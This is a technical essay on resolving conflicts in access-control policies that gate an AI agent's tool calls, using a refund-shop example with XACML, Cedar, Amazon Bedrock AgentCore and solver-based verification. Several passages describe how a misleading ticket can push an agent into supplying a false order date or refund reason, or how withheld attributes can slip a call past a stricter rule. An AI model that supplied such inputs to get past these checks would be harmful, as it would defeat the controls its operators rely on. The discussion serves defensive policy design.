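Some conflicts between rules are mistakes. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes one policy that permits refunds below $100 for gold customers and another that forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Every request that matches the permit also matches the forbid, so gold customers never get a refund. *On attribute-based usage control policy ratification for cooperative computing context* (Su and Biennier, 2018) calls this "dominance", where other rules always override a rule, so it never affects the outcome.

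The classic work on policy conflicts comes from the management of computer networks. *Conflicts in policy-based distributed systems management* (Lupu and Sloman, 1999) deals with automated management agents, which at that time were ordinary programs. The earlier *Conflict analysis for management policies* (Lupu and Sloman, 1997) distinguishes authorization policies, which cover what a manager may or may not do, from obligation policies, which cover what a manager must or must not do. These obligations are duties to initiate action, whereas an XACML obligation accompanies a decision about a request already made.

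*Modality Conflicts*, a slide from Imperial College London, lists three ways that policies can conflict. They may impose both a duty to take an action and a duty not to take it, both authorize and forbid the action, or impose a duty to take an action that the authorization policies forbid. There is no conflict when a manager is permitted to do something but has a duty not to do it, because the manager can refrain. A program can find possible conflicts of all three kinds by looking for policies with overlapping subjects, targets and actions, without understanding what the policies are for.

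Tiers are awkward to apply when a duty conflicts with a prohibition. Suppose the shop promises to repay any double charge within a day, and its system charges a customer 1,400 dollars twice. The agent must pay the refund, but the rules put that refund in tier 3. Refusing is normally the cautious choice, but here it breaks the promise. No method of choosing between permit and deny solves this, so the shop has to give the duty to someone else, for example by sending refused refunds for double charges to the finance department.

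Lupu and Sloman's earlier paper describes another conflict, which comparing permits with prohibitions would miss. One policy lets a manager sign cheques and another lets the same manager approve payments. Both are permissions, but together they break the principle that no one person should control a whole payment. The shop has this problem if the employee who tells the agent to issue a refund can also approve it. To catch this, a rule must compare the requester's identity with the approver's. XACML can represent several subjects in one request, partly because large financial transactions may need approval from people in different capacities. In Cedar, the shop could put the approver's identity in `context`.

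### Combining algorithms

XACML lets a policy's author choose how to resolve conflicts between rules, which matters even when there are only two. Suppose the shop has one rule that permits refunds below 200 dollars and another that denies refunds to any account other than the one that paid. A refund of 150 dollars to a different account matches both rules, so one permits it and the other denies it. Neither rule covers a refund of 300 dollars to the original account.

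| Algorithm | 150 dollars, different account | 300 dollars, original account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deny-overrides | Deny | NotApplicable |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | NotApplicable |
| First-applicable, amount rule first | Permit | NotApplicable |
| First-applicable, account rule first | Deny | NotApplicable |
| Only-one-applicable | Indeterminate | NotApplicable |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Deny |
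| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit |

Under deny-overrides, one Deny is enough to deny the request, and permit-overrides gives the same priority to a Permit. First-applicable uses the first rule in the list that applies, so swapping the two rules changes who gets paid. This makes long rule lists fragile, because a new rule near the top may change the outcome for many requests that rules further down used to decide.

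Only-one-applicable returns Indeterminate if more than one policy applies, so it detects conflicts rather than resolving them. It works on whole policies, so the shop would have to put each rule in its own policy. It also considers only the policies' targets, and a target can compare an attribute only with a fixed value, so the shop would need an attribute that holds the result of the account comparison.

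The last two algorithms always return Permit or Deny. Permit-unless-deny is risky for an agent because it approves any action that nobody thought to prohibit. It permits the 300-dollar refund and would also permit one for 30,000 dollars. Cedar's rule is close to deny-overrides but returns Deny instead of NotApplicable, so it would deny both refunds in the table.

The algorithm also affects which obligations the enforcement point receives. Suppose one XACML rule permits refunds up to 1,000 dollars with an obligation to get approval, and another permits refunds to long-standing customers with an obligation to log. Under permit-overrides, the engine may stop at the first Permit and return only that rule's obligations. OASIS notes that the engine may process rules in any order, so the obligations are not deterministic. A 600-dollar refund to a long-standing customer could wait for approval on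 one occasion and run unattended on another. Deny-overrides avoids this when the result is Permit, because the engine must check every rule for a Deny before permitting anything. For systems that need fully predictable obligations, OASIS recommends algorithms that evaluate rules in a fixed order.

### Taking the highest tier

Rules can also assign tiers directly. Each rule then consists of a condition $\varphi_i$ and a tier $t_i$, and a call gets the highest tier of any rule that applies to it:

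$$\text{tier}(q) = \max\{\, t_i : \varphi_i(q) \text{ is true} \,\}$$

If no rule applies, the tier is 3. With only two tiers, one for permitted calls and one for denied calls, this is deny-overrides with a default of deny. A call is permitted only if at least one rule applies and no applicable rule denies it. With four tiers, the same principle also covers logging and approval.

Because a call's tier is the maximum of the tiers assigned by the rules that match it, changing the order of the rules or duplicating one doesn't affect the result. Adding a rule can never lower the tier of a call that another rule already covers, so several departments can write rules without checking whether they have weakened each other's.

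The shop has to rewrite one of its rules to use this method. "Raise the tier by one" is an adjustment to another rule's result, and a maximum has no place for adjustments. If the shop simply put payments to different accounts in tier 2, a 600-dollar refund to a different account would satisfy two tier 2 rules and stay in tier 2. The original formula puts it in tier 3. The shop needs a further rule for the combination:

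| Condition | Tier |
| --- | --- |
| Amount below 200 dollars | 1 |
| Amount from 200 to 1,000 dollars | 2 |
| Amount above 1,000 dollars | 3 |
| Different account | 2 |
| Different account and amount of at least 200 dollars | 3 |

These five rules give the same tiers as the formula. Adding a third risk factor, such as a newly created customer account, would require deciding which combinations of factors deserve a higher tier than the individual factors do. That takes more work than raising the tier by one for each factor, but it avoids the assumption that every step between tiers is the same size.

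### Emergencies

Some rules have to lower a tier. Suppose a software fault charges thousands of customers twice, and the shop wants its agent to refund up to 1,000 dollars per order unattended until the fault is fixed. It adds a rule that puts these refunds in tier 1. Under the highest-tier method, the new rule has no effect on a 600-dollar refund, because the existing rule for amounts from 200 to 1,000 dollars still puts it in tier 2.

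The four Cedar policies behave differently. They contain no prohibition on unattended refunds of 600 dollars to the original account. Such refunds need approval only because no policy permits them to run unattended, so the shop can add one that does:

```
@id("double-charge-incident")
permit (principal, action == Action::"RefundUnattended", resource)
when { context.incidentOpen && resource.chargedTwice && context.amount <= 1000 };
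```

A 600-dollar refund to the original account now runs unattended. The same refund to a different account is still in tier 3, because both forbid policies still apply. A later policy can therefore relax a limit that comes from a missing permit, but not one written as a forbid. If the shop wants its 1,000-dollar ceiling to hold in every emergency, it should write the ceiling as a forbid.

An exception to a forbid rule is harder to express. Suppose a bank collapses and customers need small refunds sent to new accounts. A refund below 200 dollars should run unattended, the same refund to a different account should wait for approval, and it should run unattended again if the original bank has closed. Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer (2026) prove in *Expressiveness and Convertibility of Rule-Based Access Control Policies* that no policy can express this pattern if it uses deny-overrides, denies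 by default and never tests whether a condition is false. Some rule must deny the small refund to a different account permission to run unattended. That rule's conditions are still true when the bank has closed, so it still applies, and its Deny overrides any Permit.

The proof also covers other algorithms. First-applicable can express any pattern, because the exception can go above the prohibition. Permit-overrides with a default of deny cannot express even a simple exception such as "small refunds, except to different accounts", since its deny rules never change an outcome. Masoumzadeh and colleagues also show that permit rules alone can express any pattern if they can test whether conditions are false. Cedar allows such tests, so the shop can add the clause `unless { resource.bankClosed }` to `other-account`. Anyone who reviews the prohibition will then see the exception. But the person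 handling the emergency must be able to edit that policy, and if several forbid policies block the refund, each needs the same clause.

Another solution is to give rules priorities. NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes a Cedar-based service in which the outcome depends on a configured priority between permits and forbids. An emergency rule with the highest priority would work immediately, but it could override rules that the shop didn't mean to suspend, such as a freeze on stolen cards.

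The shop can limit this danger by dividing its rules into ordinary rules and fixed minimums. An active emergency rule replaces the ordinary result, and the engine then takes the maximum of that result and any fixed minimum that applies:

$$\text{tier}(q) = \max\big(\text{minimum}(q),\; \text{emergency}(q) \text{ if active, otherwise } \text{ordinary}(q)\big)$$

If the shop makes both account rules fixed minimums, a refund for a 600-dollar double charge drops from tier 2 to tier 1 during the incident if it goes to the original account, but stays in tier 3 if it goes to a different one. XACML allows a similar arrangement because policy sets can contain other policy sets, each with its own combining algorithm. The shop could use first-applicable to choose between the emergency and ordinary rules, then deny-overrides to enforce the minimums.

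### Company, user and task policies

Conflicts are more common when several people write the rules. Suppose the company uses the tiers above. The manager who supervises the agent wants to approve every refund over 50 dollars. Today's task is to clear a backlog of late deliveries, and its instructions allow unattended refunds up to 300 dollars. For refunds to the original account, the results would be:

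| Refund | Company | Manager | Task | Highest tier | Most specific rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 89 dollars | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 250 dollars | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Taking the highest tier respects everyone's limits. Su and Biennier use deny-overrides for a comparable reason. They argue that when several organizations combine their data, a user should get a right over the result only if every provider agrees. Taking the highest tier also gives each rule author a veto. A manager who sets every refund to tier 3 can stop the agent from issuing any, even if the company wants customers paid.

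The last column follows another common principle, that the more specific rule wins. File systems often work this way. A user may have permission to read a group of files while a separate rule makes one of them unreadable. Su and Biennier's method uses this principle as well as deny-overrides. The specific rule is stricter in their file example but looser in the shop, where it removes the approval that both the company and the manager wanted. Whether that is acceptable depends on who wrote the task's instructions and whether that person had the authority to relax the company's limits, neither of which can be determined from how specific the rule is.

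Two rules can also assign the same tier but disagree about who must approve the action. The company and the manager both put the 250-dollar refund in tier 2, but the company may require approval from the finance department while the manager expects to give it personally. Taking the highest tier still gives tier 2, and one approval would release the payment. XACML under deny-overrides could return two obligations, one for each approver. In Cedar, the shop could make a separate authorization request for each.

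Authors may also use different words for the same thing, so that rules which should conflict don't. OASIS gives the example of an engineering department in which everyone except secretaries may change source code. The department merges with another, where secretaries are called administrative assistants. The exception doesn't match the new title, so the assistants can change the code. The shop would have the same problem if it prohibited unattended refunds on orders labelled "gift card" and a new sales system labelled those orders "voucher".

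### Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an AWS product that checks agents' tool calls at a gateway. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, it applies Cedar's decision rule unchanged. In AWS's examples, the principal is an authenticated user, the action is a tool such as `ProcessRefund`, and the tool call's arguments appear under `context.input`.

The gateway also uses the policies when the agent asks which tools exist, leaving out any that the policies would always deny. An administrator can describe a rule in English and have a language model translate it into Cedar. Automated checks then look for errors, such as conditions that can never be true. The product logs each decision and also supports Dogwood, a language for rules that depend on earlier actions in a session.

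AWS advises against relying on human approval as the main control, because it reduces the agent's autonomy and people grow tired of approving requests. The shop could still build tier 2 by registering two tools, one that pays a refund immediately and another that submits it to staff for approval. The agent would choose between them, but the shop would not have to trust its choice, because the gateway would check each tool against that tool's own policies. If the gateway denied an immediate refund, the agent could then submit it for approval.

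### When an attribute decides which rule wins

A conflict becomes a security problem if an attacker can set an attribute that determines which rules apply. Suppose the policy for double charges tested `context.reason == "double charge"`, using the reason given in the tool call, instead of checking `resource.chargedTwice` in the payments database. During the incident, a 600-dollar refund to the original account would be in tier 2 if the agent gave "changed my mind" as the reason, but in tier 1 if it gave "double charge". A customer could then avoid review by claiming a double charge in the ticket.

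Let $u$ stand for the attributes an attacker can set without changing what the call does, and $v$ for all the others. The protection that the policy really provides for a call $a$ is the lowest tier the attacker can reach:

$$\text{effective tier}(a, v) = \min_{u}\; \pi(a, u, v)$$

The effective tier for the 600-dollar refund is 1. The policy still contains a rule requiring approval for refunds from 200 to 1,000 dollars, but during the incident that rule protects the shop only against people who give a different reason for the refund.

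An attacker can exploit each method of resolving conflicts in a different way. Under first-applicable, where the first matching rule wins, the attacker can try to match a permissive rule near the top of the list. If the most specific rule wins, the attacker can supply details that match a narrow exception. Taking the highest tier, or letting forbids override permits, prevents both attacks, but the attacker can still try to stop the strict rule from applying.

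One of AWS's examples has this weakness. A permit allows refunds below 500 dollars, and a forbid blocks any refund more than 90 days after the order date. AWS uses the pair to show, correctly, that the order of evaluation does not matter. But the forbid reads the date from `context.input.orderDate`, and AWS explains in the same article that the language model supplies tool inputs. Suppose a customer requests a 400-dollar refund on a 200-day-old order. Cedar denies the request if the agent supplies the true date, because the forbid matches. But if a misleading ticket persuades the agent to enter last week's date, only the permit matches, so Cedar allows the request and the refund tool pays it unless the tool checks the date itself.

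The destination account is less open to this kind of abuse, because if the agent enters the original account to avoid `other-account`, the money goes there. A false order date changes the decision but not the payment, so the shop should take the date from its order database.

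## What verification of a policy proves

Suppose the shop runs its refund policies through automated verification before the agent goes live, and the tools report no errors. "Verified" could then mean that the policy engine implements its language correctly, that the policy has some stated property, or that the policy matches what its authors intended. For a Cedar policy, AWS's own proofs and tests support the claim about the engine, and an SMT solver can determine whether the policy has the stated property. It is harder to establish that the policy matches its authors' intentions, because a program can only compare the policy with another formal statement that somebody had to write.

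### Testing the engine against a proved model

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that AWS wrote the core of the Cedar language twice. One version is a short model in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant (software that checks every step of a mathematical proof). The other is the Rust program that companies run. The parts that evaluate policies and reach a decision take 897 lines in Lean and 4,877 in Rust, where the code also includes optimizations and more helpful error messages.

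The team proved seven properties of the Lean model. Several restate Cedar's decision rule, for instance that a matching forbid policy always leads to a denial and that the order of the policies makes no difference. Another is that evaluation always terminates. The longest proof concerns the validator, a program that checks policies against a schema declaring the types of data a request may contain. If the validator accepts a policy, evaluating it on a request that fits the schema never causes a type error, such as testing whether an account is less than 200. This matters for safety because Cedar ignores any policy that raises an error, so a type error in a forbid policy could let through a request that the policy was meant to block.

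These proofs apply to the Lean model, but companies run the Rust program. AWS could have deployed code generated from the model, but few developers know Lean and the generated code would be hard to debug. Tools for proving Rust programs correct could not yet handle enough of the language. The team therefore settled for differential random testing, in which a program generates random policies, data and requests, runs both versions on them and reports any disagreement. In 2024, each test ran for six hours a day, and most tests covered millions of inputs.

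| How the team found the bugs | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempting proofs about the validator | 4 | The validator never finished on certain inputs |
| Comparing Rust and Lean decisions | 6 | Rust accepted octal numbers in IP addresses and Lean did not |
| Comparing Rust and Lean validators | 4 | Rust rejected some valid policies |
| Printing a policy and reading it back | 8 | The parser misread text patterns |
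| Checking that validated policies raise no type errors | 3 | The validator ignored part of some type names |

Some of the disagreements came from errors in the model. For example, it rejected a valid form of IPv6 address. In another case, the two versions measured string length in different units, and the team dropped the feature because it would have confused users too.

Testing also missed bugs. Random inputs almost never trigger the endless loop in the validator, so only the attempt at a proof exposed it. Disselkoen and colleagues list eight more bugs that the tests missed, including an error in the Rust version of `in`, the operator that tests whether a user belongs to a group. The parser has no Lean model, so it could in principle misread a policy and pass the wrong version to a correct evaluator. A case study from Lean reports that AWS releases a new version of Cedar only if the model,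 proofs and differential tests are up to date.

The shop therefore has good reason to expect Cedar to evaluate its four refund policies as written. But Cedar's proofs do not cover the gateway, which is separate code that fetches the attributes, sends Cedar two queries and turns the results into a tier.

### Turning a policy into a formula

Testing sample refunds cannot prove a property of the policies, because a Cedar integer alone has $2^{64}$ possible values. An SMT solver instead treats the amount and the accounts as unknowns and searches for values that satisfy a formula.

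Cutler and colleagues built a "symbolic compiler" that produces such formulas from Cedar policies. It translates integers into 64-bit numbers and text into strings. It represents an order as an ID, and an unspecified function assigns attributes to each ID. The solver may choose any values and any such function that fit the schema, so its choices cover every request and every database state the schema allows.

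Without a constraint on group membership, the solver could report a violation that occurs only in an impossible database, such as one where team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. The compiler rules out such loops only for the teams and other entities that the policy's expressions refer to, because a rule covering all possible teams can prevent the solver from reaching an answer. Cutler and colleagues proved that this limited rule is enough to make the analysis sound, meaning that a property holds whenever the analysis reports that it does, and complete, meaning that every reported violation is real.

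The refund policies provide a small example. The shop still has to check that every call allowed unattended is also allowed with approval. Let $x$ be the amount, $a$ the destination account and $p$ the account that paid for the order. The four policies allow a refund to run unattended if $U$ is true and with approval if $V$ is true:

$$U = (x < 200) \wedge \neg(a \neq p)$$

$$V = (x \leq 1000) \wedge \neg(x \geq 200 \wedge a \neq p)$$

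A violation would be a refund that satisfies $U$ but not $V$. The solver looks for one by trying to satisfy

$$U \wedge \neg V, \quad \text{where} \quad \neg V = (x > 1000) \vee (x \geq 200 \wedge a \neq p)$$

$V$ can be false in two ways. Either the amount is above 1,000, or it is at least 200 and the accounts differ. $U$ requires an amount below 200, which rules out both. No values satisfy the formula, so the property holds for every amount and every pair of accounts.

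If somebody adds a policy that permits unattended refunds up to 1,500 dollars, $U$ becomes $(x \leq 1500) \wedge (a = p)$, and the solver can satisfy the formula with an amount of 1,001 and matching accounts. It returns these values as a counterexample, which is more useful to the person fixing the policy than a report that the check failed.

The presentation *Lean* lists a Cedar query that checks whether one policy set implies another. To use it here, the shop would put the unattended rules and the approval rules in separate sets and use the same action name in both, because the query compares their decisions on the same request.

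Solvers also find cases that people overlook. The shop might ask whether Cedar ever allows an unattended refund of zero dollars or less. It does, because `small-amount` permits any amount below 200, including −50. Depending on how the payment tool treats negative numbers, such a refund might charge the customer. A Cedar schema can declare that an amount is an integer but not that it is positive, so the shop needs another forbid policy. The solver finds this problem only if somebody thinks to ask about it, though.

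In 2024, Cutler and colleagues reported that encoding and solving a question about their example policies took 75.1 milliseconds on average. They had proved the encoding correct on paper and were still working on the proof in Lean. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* announced the finished proof in June 2025, along with an open-source release of the compiler. Cedar (2025) released a Rust version in November.

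Some parts of the process remain unproved. *Lean* notes that users still have to trust the solver and the code that writes formulas in its input format. Each new kind of analysis also needs its own proof. Torlak (2026) warns in *SymCert* that a subtle encoding mistake can silently make an analysis unsound and that testing alone rarely catches it. SymCert supplies verified components that developers can use to build further analyses.

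### Comparing versions and finding conflicts

In 2005, before Cedar existed, Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues presented Margrave, a tool for analysing XACML policies. It turned a policy into a decision diagram, a compact graph that leads from attribute values to a decision, and used the graph to check properties. It could also perform change-impact analysis, which compares two versions of a policy and reports the requests whose decisions differ. For this analysis, the policy's author doesn't have to state a property in advance, but does have to judge whether the differences were intended.

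For example, the shop might add the exception for closed banks, `unless { resource.bankClosed }`, to `other-account`. The analysis should report only that refunds below 200 dollars to a different account may now run unattended if the original bank has closed. A 600-dollar refund still can't run unattended, because no policy permits it. Any other change in the report would mean the edit is wrong.

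Amazon's Zelkova, which Backes, Bolignano and colleagues described in 2018, applies SMT solvers to the policies that control access to AWS's cloud services. In July 2024, AWS added a check to its Access Analyzer service for whether a policy gives the public access to a resource. AWS can write this check once because "no public access" means the same thing for every customer, whereas the shop has to state its own refund limits.

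For Cedar, AWS provides a command-line tool that classifies a new policy set as equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. In one of AWS's examples, a bulk discount excludes limited-edition products. A developer adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders of more than 200 units. The new policy is longer and looks stricter, but it is more permissive, because an order for 73 limited-edition items now qualifies for the discount.

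The same tool searches a single policy set for conflicts and redundant rules. Each search checks whether a formula is unsatisfiable. In the table, $P$ and $P'$ are the conditions of two different permit policies, and $F$ is the condition of a forbid policy.

| Problem | Formula with no solution | Example in the refund rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible condition | $P$ | A permit for amounts below 200 and above 1,000 |
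| Shadowed permit | $P \wedge \neg P'$ | A new permit for unattended refunds below 100, which `small-amount` already covers |
| Permit that a forbid cancels | $P \wedge \neg F$ | A permit for unattended refunds below 50 to a different account, which `other-account` blocks |
| Complete denial | The condition for any request to succeed | A forbid on all unattended refunds |

AWS runs checks like these when an administrator attaches policies to an AgentCore gateway, and the operation fails if a check finds an error. The checks are useful because they require no information about the policy's purpose. For example, a rule that can never have any effect is probably a mistake in any business.

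For the same reason, they miss a rule that has the wrong effect. `other-account` overrides `small-amount` for some refunds but not all, so the tool doesn't report the overlap. The shop wanted that overlap, but the tool also wouldn't report an accidental partial overlap, or an approval limit mistyped as 10,000 dollars instead of 1,000.

### From written requirements to a policy

*RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) gives an example of a policy that passes such generic checks but is still wrong. A company lets its finance managers make payments only during business hours. The invoice must already be approved, but this requirement alone is waived when the manager is on the company network. A natural translation uses one permit for approved invoices during business hours and another for requests from the company network. Both are valid Cedar and each has an effect, but the second omits the business-hours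 condition, so a manager on the company network can issue payments at midnight.

Language models now write many such policies, and they often make this kind of mistake. Zhou and colleagues gave 375 written requirements and their schemas to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. At least 97% of the policies were valid Cedar, but only 33.6% of Astra's and 30.7% of Opus's passed every check in a plan that defined the correct behaviour. Both models were more likely to allow too much than too little. Astra's policies failed 35.7% of the checks for excessive access and 20.3% of those for missing access, while Opus's failed 39.6% and 12.4%.

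The plans came from AutoCedar, a system that Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, designed to establish what a policy should do before a model writes it. A plan consists mainly of floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling is a set that contains every request it may allow. If $L$ is the union of the floors for an action, $H$ the intersection of its ceilings and $\text{sem}(P)$ the set of requests that policy $P$ allows, then for that action the policy must satisfy

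$$L \subseteq \text{sem}(P) \subseteq H$$

For the shop, a floor might contain refunds below 100 dollars to the original account, which must run unattended. A ceiling might exclude every unattended refund to a different account. The policy could either allow or exclude anything between the two. If the written requirements are complete, the floor and the ceiling coincide and leave no choice.

AutoCedar builds the plan from small pieces. A model first proposes the vocabulary, such as the attributes of an order. It then works out which actions each sentence of the requirements affects and translates each condition into a short Cedar rule. A reviewer, either a person or another model, sees each rule in plain English beside its source sentence and approves or rejects it. Ordinary code combines the approved rules into floors and ceilings. A model then drafts the policy, and the solver checks the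 draft against the plan. If the check fails, the model receives the counterexample and an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy, but it cannot change the plan.

Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on 200 requirements for which they had reference policies. Using GPT-6-Luna, AutoCedar produced a policy that allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly with the same schemas. Three runs didn't finish. The other 19 policies passed all of AutoCedar's checks but were wrong because the plans were wrong. In 16 of these, a floor required the policy to allow requests that the reference denied. In two, a ceiling excluded requests that the reference allowed, and one plan had both faults.

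The solver worked correctly in all 19 cases, so a better solver would not have helped, though a better reviewer might have. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the version in which people review the pieces. Their test may also have been easier than real work, since a model wrote the requirements from structured specifications, and those requirements were more explicit than most company documents.

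Errors in the schema's vocabulary are especially hard to notice later. In a music app example, band members are meant to be able to download tracks from their own band's new album. If the schema records only that a user has the role "band member", the rule lets members of any band download them. All later checks use the same schema, so none of them can detect the problem. The shop would make the same mistake if its schema recorded that a user was a customer but not which orders were theirs.

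*RAISE* uses AutoCedar's checks to train smaller models. Zhou and colleagues first trained two open models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, on thousands of requirements paired with policies that had passed their verification plans. They then used reinforcement learning, giving the models failed checks and counterexamples as hints on problems the models could not solve. The 9-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 2.7% to 42.9% after the first stage and to 46.9% after the second. The larger model reached 48.0%.

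Both trained models beat the frontier models on this test, but the comparison favours them because the same process produced their training data and the plans used for grading. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned how that process interprets ambiguous requirements. Feedback from the solver helped more than the second stage of training. When the 9-billion-parameter model from the first stage was given its failed checks and allowed to revise its policy once, its success rate rose to 64.0%. Telling it only that the policy had failed raised the rate to 45.3%.

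*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a method for turning an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and a company's written policies into Cedar rules. One model drafts the rules, Cedar's tools check them for syntax errors, schema errors and contradictions, and another model judges whether they match the text. The test case was a policy of 88 rules for agents that work with medical records. Earlier researchers had written code for 23 of these by hand. A model also transcribed constraints from that earlier code, so not all the Cedar rules came from the written policy.

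Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions to see which ones the Cedar rules would have blocked. Even in sessions where the 23 hand-coded rules had been active, the Cedar rules blocked 167 of 300 ordinary sessions and 42 of 49 in which the prompts tried to provoke violations. They interpret this as wider coverage of the policy. But the rules also blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary sessions in which the agent tried to change a record, only one fewer than a ban on all changes would have blocked. Some of these blocks may be correct, since the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and obtain confirmation before changing anything. The block rate doesn't show how many were correct, and the study did not measure whether agents could still do their work.

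These designs differ mainly in what the solver compares the policy with. AgentCore's authoring tool and the system of Mondl and colleagues look for general faults such as contradictions, and the latter relies on a model to judge the meaning. AutoCedar also checks the policy against a target for each requirement, which catches more errors, but the targets themselves can be wrong and need review. The shop could manage this review because it has only a few refund rules and its staff know what those rules should do. A person reading 88 rules for a hospital is more likely to approve a wrong one.

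### What the proofs range over

All the solver's results depend on the schema. If $\Sigma$ is the schema and $R_\Sigma$ the set of requests that fit it, together with the stored data needed to evaluate them, a proof that policy $\pi$ has property $\varphi$ establishes that

$$\forall r \in R_\Sigma : \; \varphi(r, \pi(r))$$

The proof covers every combination of attribute values that the schema allows, including combinations that will never occur, so in that respect it is much stronger than any test. But each $r$ is a single request, so the proof doesn't limit the total of ten small refunds. It also doesn't check whether the values in $r$ are accurate. For example, the schema can require the value recorded for the account that paid for an order to be an account, but it can't ensure that the right account was recorded.

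Suppose a thief gets into a customer's profile at the shop and replaces the saved card, card A, with card B. A badly designed update then changes the records of old orders to show that card B paid for them. The thief opens a ticket and asks for a 180-dollar refund.

| Attribute | Value the engine receives | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount | 180 dollars | 180 dollars |
| Destination account | Card B | Card B |
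| Account that paid for the order | Card B | Card A |
| **Resulting tier** | **1, runs and is logged** | **2, waits for approval** |

`small-amount` matches, but `other-account` does not, because the two cards appear to be the same. Cedar allows the refund to run unattended, and the thief receives the money.

The verification was correct throughout. The engine followed the definition of its language. The solver had proved that Cedar never allows an unattended refund if the destination differs from `paidFrom`, and in this request they were equal. The policy also matched the shop's intent, which is to let small refunds to the original card run without approval.

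To see the gap, let $r$ be the true request and $\hat{r}$ the version with the values that the engine receives. The proof guarantees $\varphi(\hat{r}, \pi(\hat{r}))$, but the shop needs $\varphi(r, \pi(\hat{r}))$, meaning that the engine's decision is acceptable given the facts. The proof gives the shop what it needs if $r$ and $\hat{r}$ agree on every attribute that affects the decision or the property, but in the example they differ on one such attribute.

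A solver can at least identify the attributes on which a decision depends. The shop could copy its unattended rules, replace `resource.paidFrom` in the copy with a new attribute of the same type, and have the solver check whether the two policy sets are equivalent. They are not, and the counterexample would be a refund below 200 dollars whose destination matches only one of the two attributes. An attacker who can change `paidFrom` can therefore change the decision. The same test on AWS's 90-day refund rule would show that the decision depends on the order date. The test does not distinguish between the paying account and the order date, although the shop's payment system supplies the first and the language model supplies the second.

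## Missing and withheld context

In the solver's checks, the field for the account that paid for an order always had a value. In practice, a database can time out, a component can drop a field, or a person can leave out a fact that counts against them. If a policy treats a missing fact as false, an omission can move a call into a lower tier.

### Attribute hiding

*PTaCL* (Crampton and Morisset, 2011) describes the attribute-hiding attack, in which a user suppresses attributes to get a more favourable decision. It models a request as a set of name-value pairs in which a name can appear more than once. In the paper's example, employees of firm A may read its confidential documents unless they also work for its direct competitor, B. Anyone may read the other documents.

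| Request | Intended decision |
| --- | --- |
| employer A, confidential | Allow |
| employer A, employer B, confidential | Deny |
| not confidential | Allow |
| confidential | Deny, or report an error |

A woman who works for both firms should get the decision in the second row. If she hides her job at B, her request becomes identical to the one in the first row and the policy allows it. This is partial hiding, because she removes one value of an attribute and leaves another. If she hides both employers, she removes the whole attribute and sends the request in the last row.

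The engine can detect the second trick, since a policy can require any request for a confidential document to include an employer. But it can't detect partial hiding from the request alone, because an honest employee of A would send the same request. The shop would have this problem if it kept a list of fraud warnings for each customer and the lookup returned only some of them.

### Monotone policies

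A policy is monotone if removing information from a request never gives a more favourable decision. Crampton and Morisset (2012), in *Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems*, define this with two orderings. Let $q \sqsubseteq q'$ mean that $q'$ contains all the information in $q$ and possibly more, and let a higher decision be better for the requester. A policy $\phi$ is monotone if

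$$q \sqsubseteq q' \;\Rightarrow\; \phi(q) \leq \phi(q')$$

With risk tiers, a lower number is better for the requester, so the inequality is reversed:

$$q \sqsubseteq q' \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(q) \geq \pi(q')$$

Removing information from a request never lowers its tier. The shop can test this by deleting one attribute at a time from each possible request, because a series of deletions can lower the tier only if at least one deletion in it does.

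Firm A's rule cannot be monotone. The first request in the table is a subset of the second, so a monotone policy that denies the second must also deny the first, and then no employee of A could read anything confidential. The same applies to any rule that allows an action unless the request contains some damaging fact. The shop's highest-tier method is also vulnerable to withheld facts if a rule doesn't apply when the request lacks one of its attributes. Each extra fact can then trigger another rule and raise the tier, so a requester does best by supplying just enough facts to match one lenient rule.

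Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006), in *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*, had already proved that a core subset of XACML lacks this property, which they call safety. Their counterexample is a policy that lets everyone except doctors use a log. The policy denies a request that includes the role "doctor" but permits the same request if the role is missing. This can happen without an attacker if the program that assembles the request fails to look up the role.

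They compare XACML with Lithium, a policy language based on first-order logic. In Lithium, a rule about people who are not doctors applies only if the available facts establish that a person is not a doctor. Lithium is safe in their sense, but it often reaches no decision, and somebody may have to state many things that are not true of a person. An undecided result can be useful because it signals that the system should fetch more information before trying again.

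### Separating unknown from false

In PTaCL, Crampton and Morisset's policy language, a request can match a rule's target, contain the target's attribute with only other values, or lack the attribute. If the attribute is missing, the engine computes the decision both as if the target had matched and as if it had not, and returns the set of results. A cautious system then grants access only if "allow" is the only result in the set. The request without any employer fails this test because one of its possible results is "deny".

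Earlier languages also had a result for errors, but their designers assumed that errors came from faulty equipment or networks, so the engine did its best to reach a decision anyway. Crampton and Morisset assume that somebody may have caused the error on purpose.

The same idea works for tiers. Let $C(q)$ be the set of complete requests that agree with $q$ on every attribute it contains, and assume that each attribute has one value. The cautious tier is the highest that any of them would get:

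$$\pi^*(q) = \max\{\pi(c) : c \in C(q)\}$$

This policy is monotone whatever $\pi$ is, because adding an attribute to $q$ can only remove members from $C(q)$, and the maximum of a smaller set cannot be higher. If the shop doesn't know which account paid for an order, a 150-dollar refund could belong in tier 1 or tier 2, so it goes in tier 2. A 600-dollar refund could belong in tier 2 or tier 3, so the engine refuses it. A 1,500-dollar refund is in tier 3 either way. The missing fact therefore never raises the tier above the highest one that its possible values would give.

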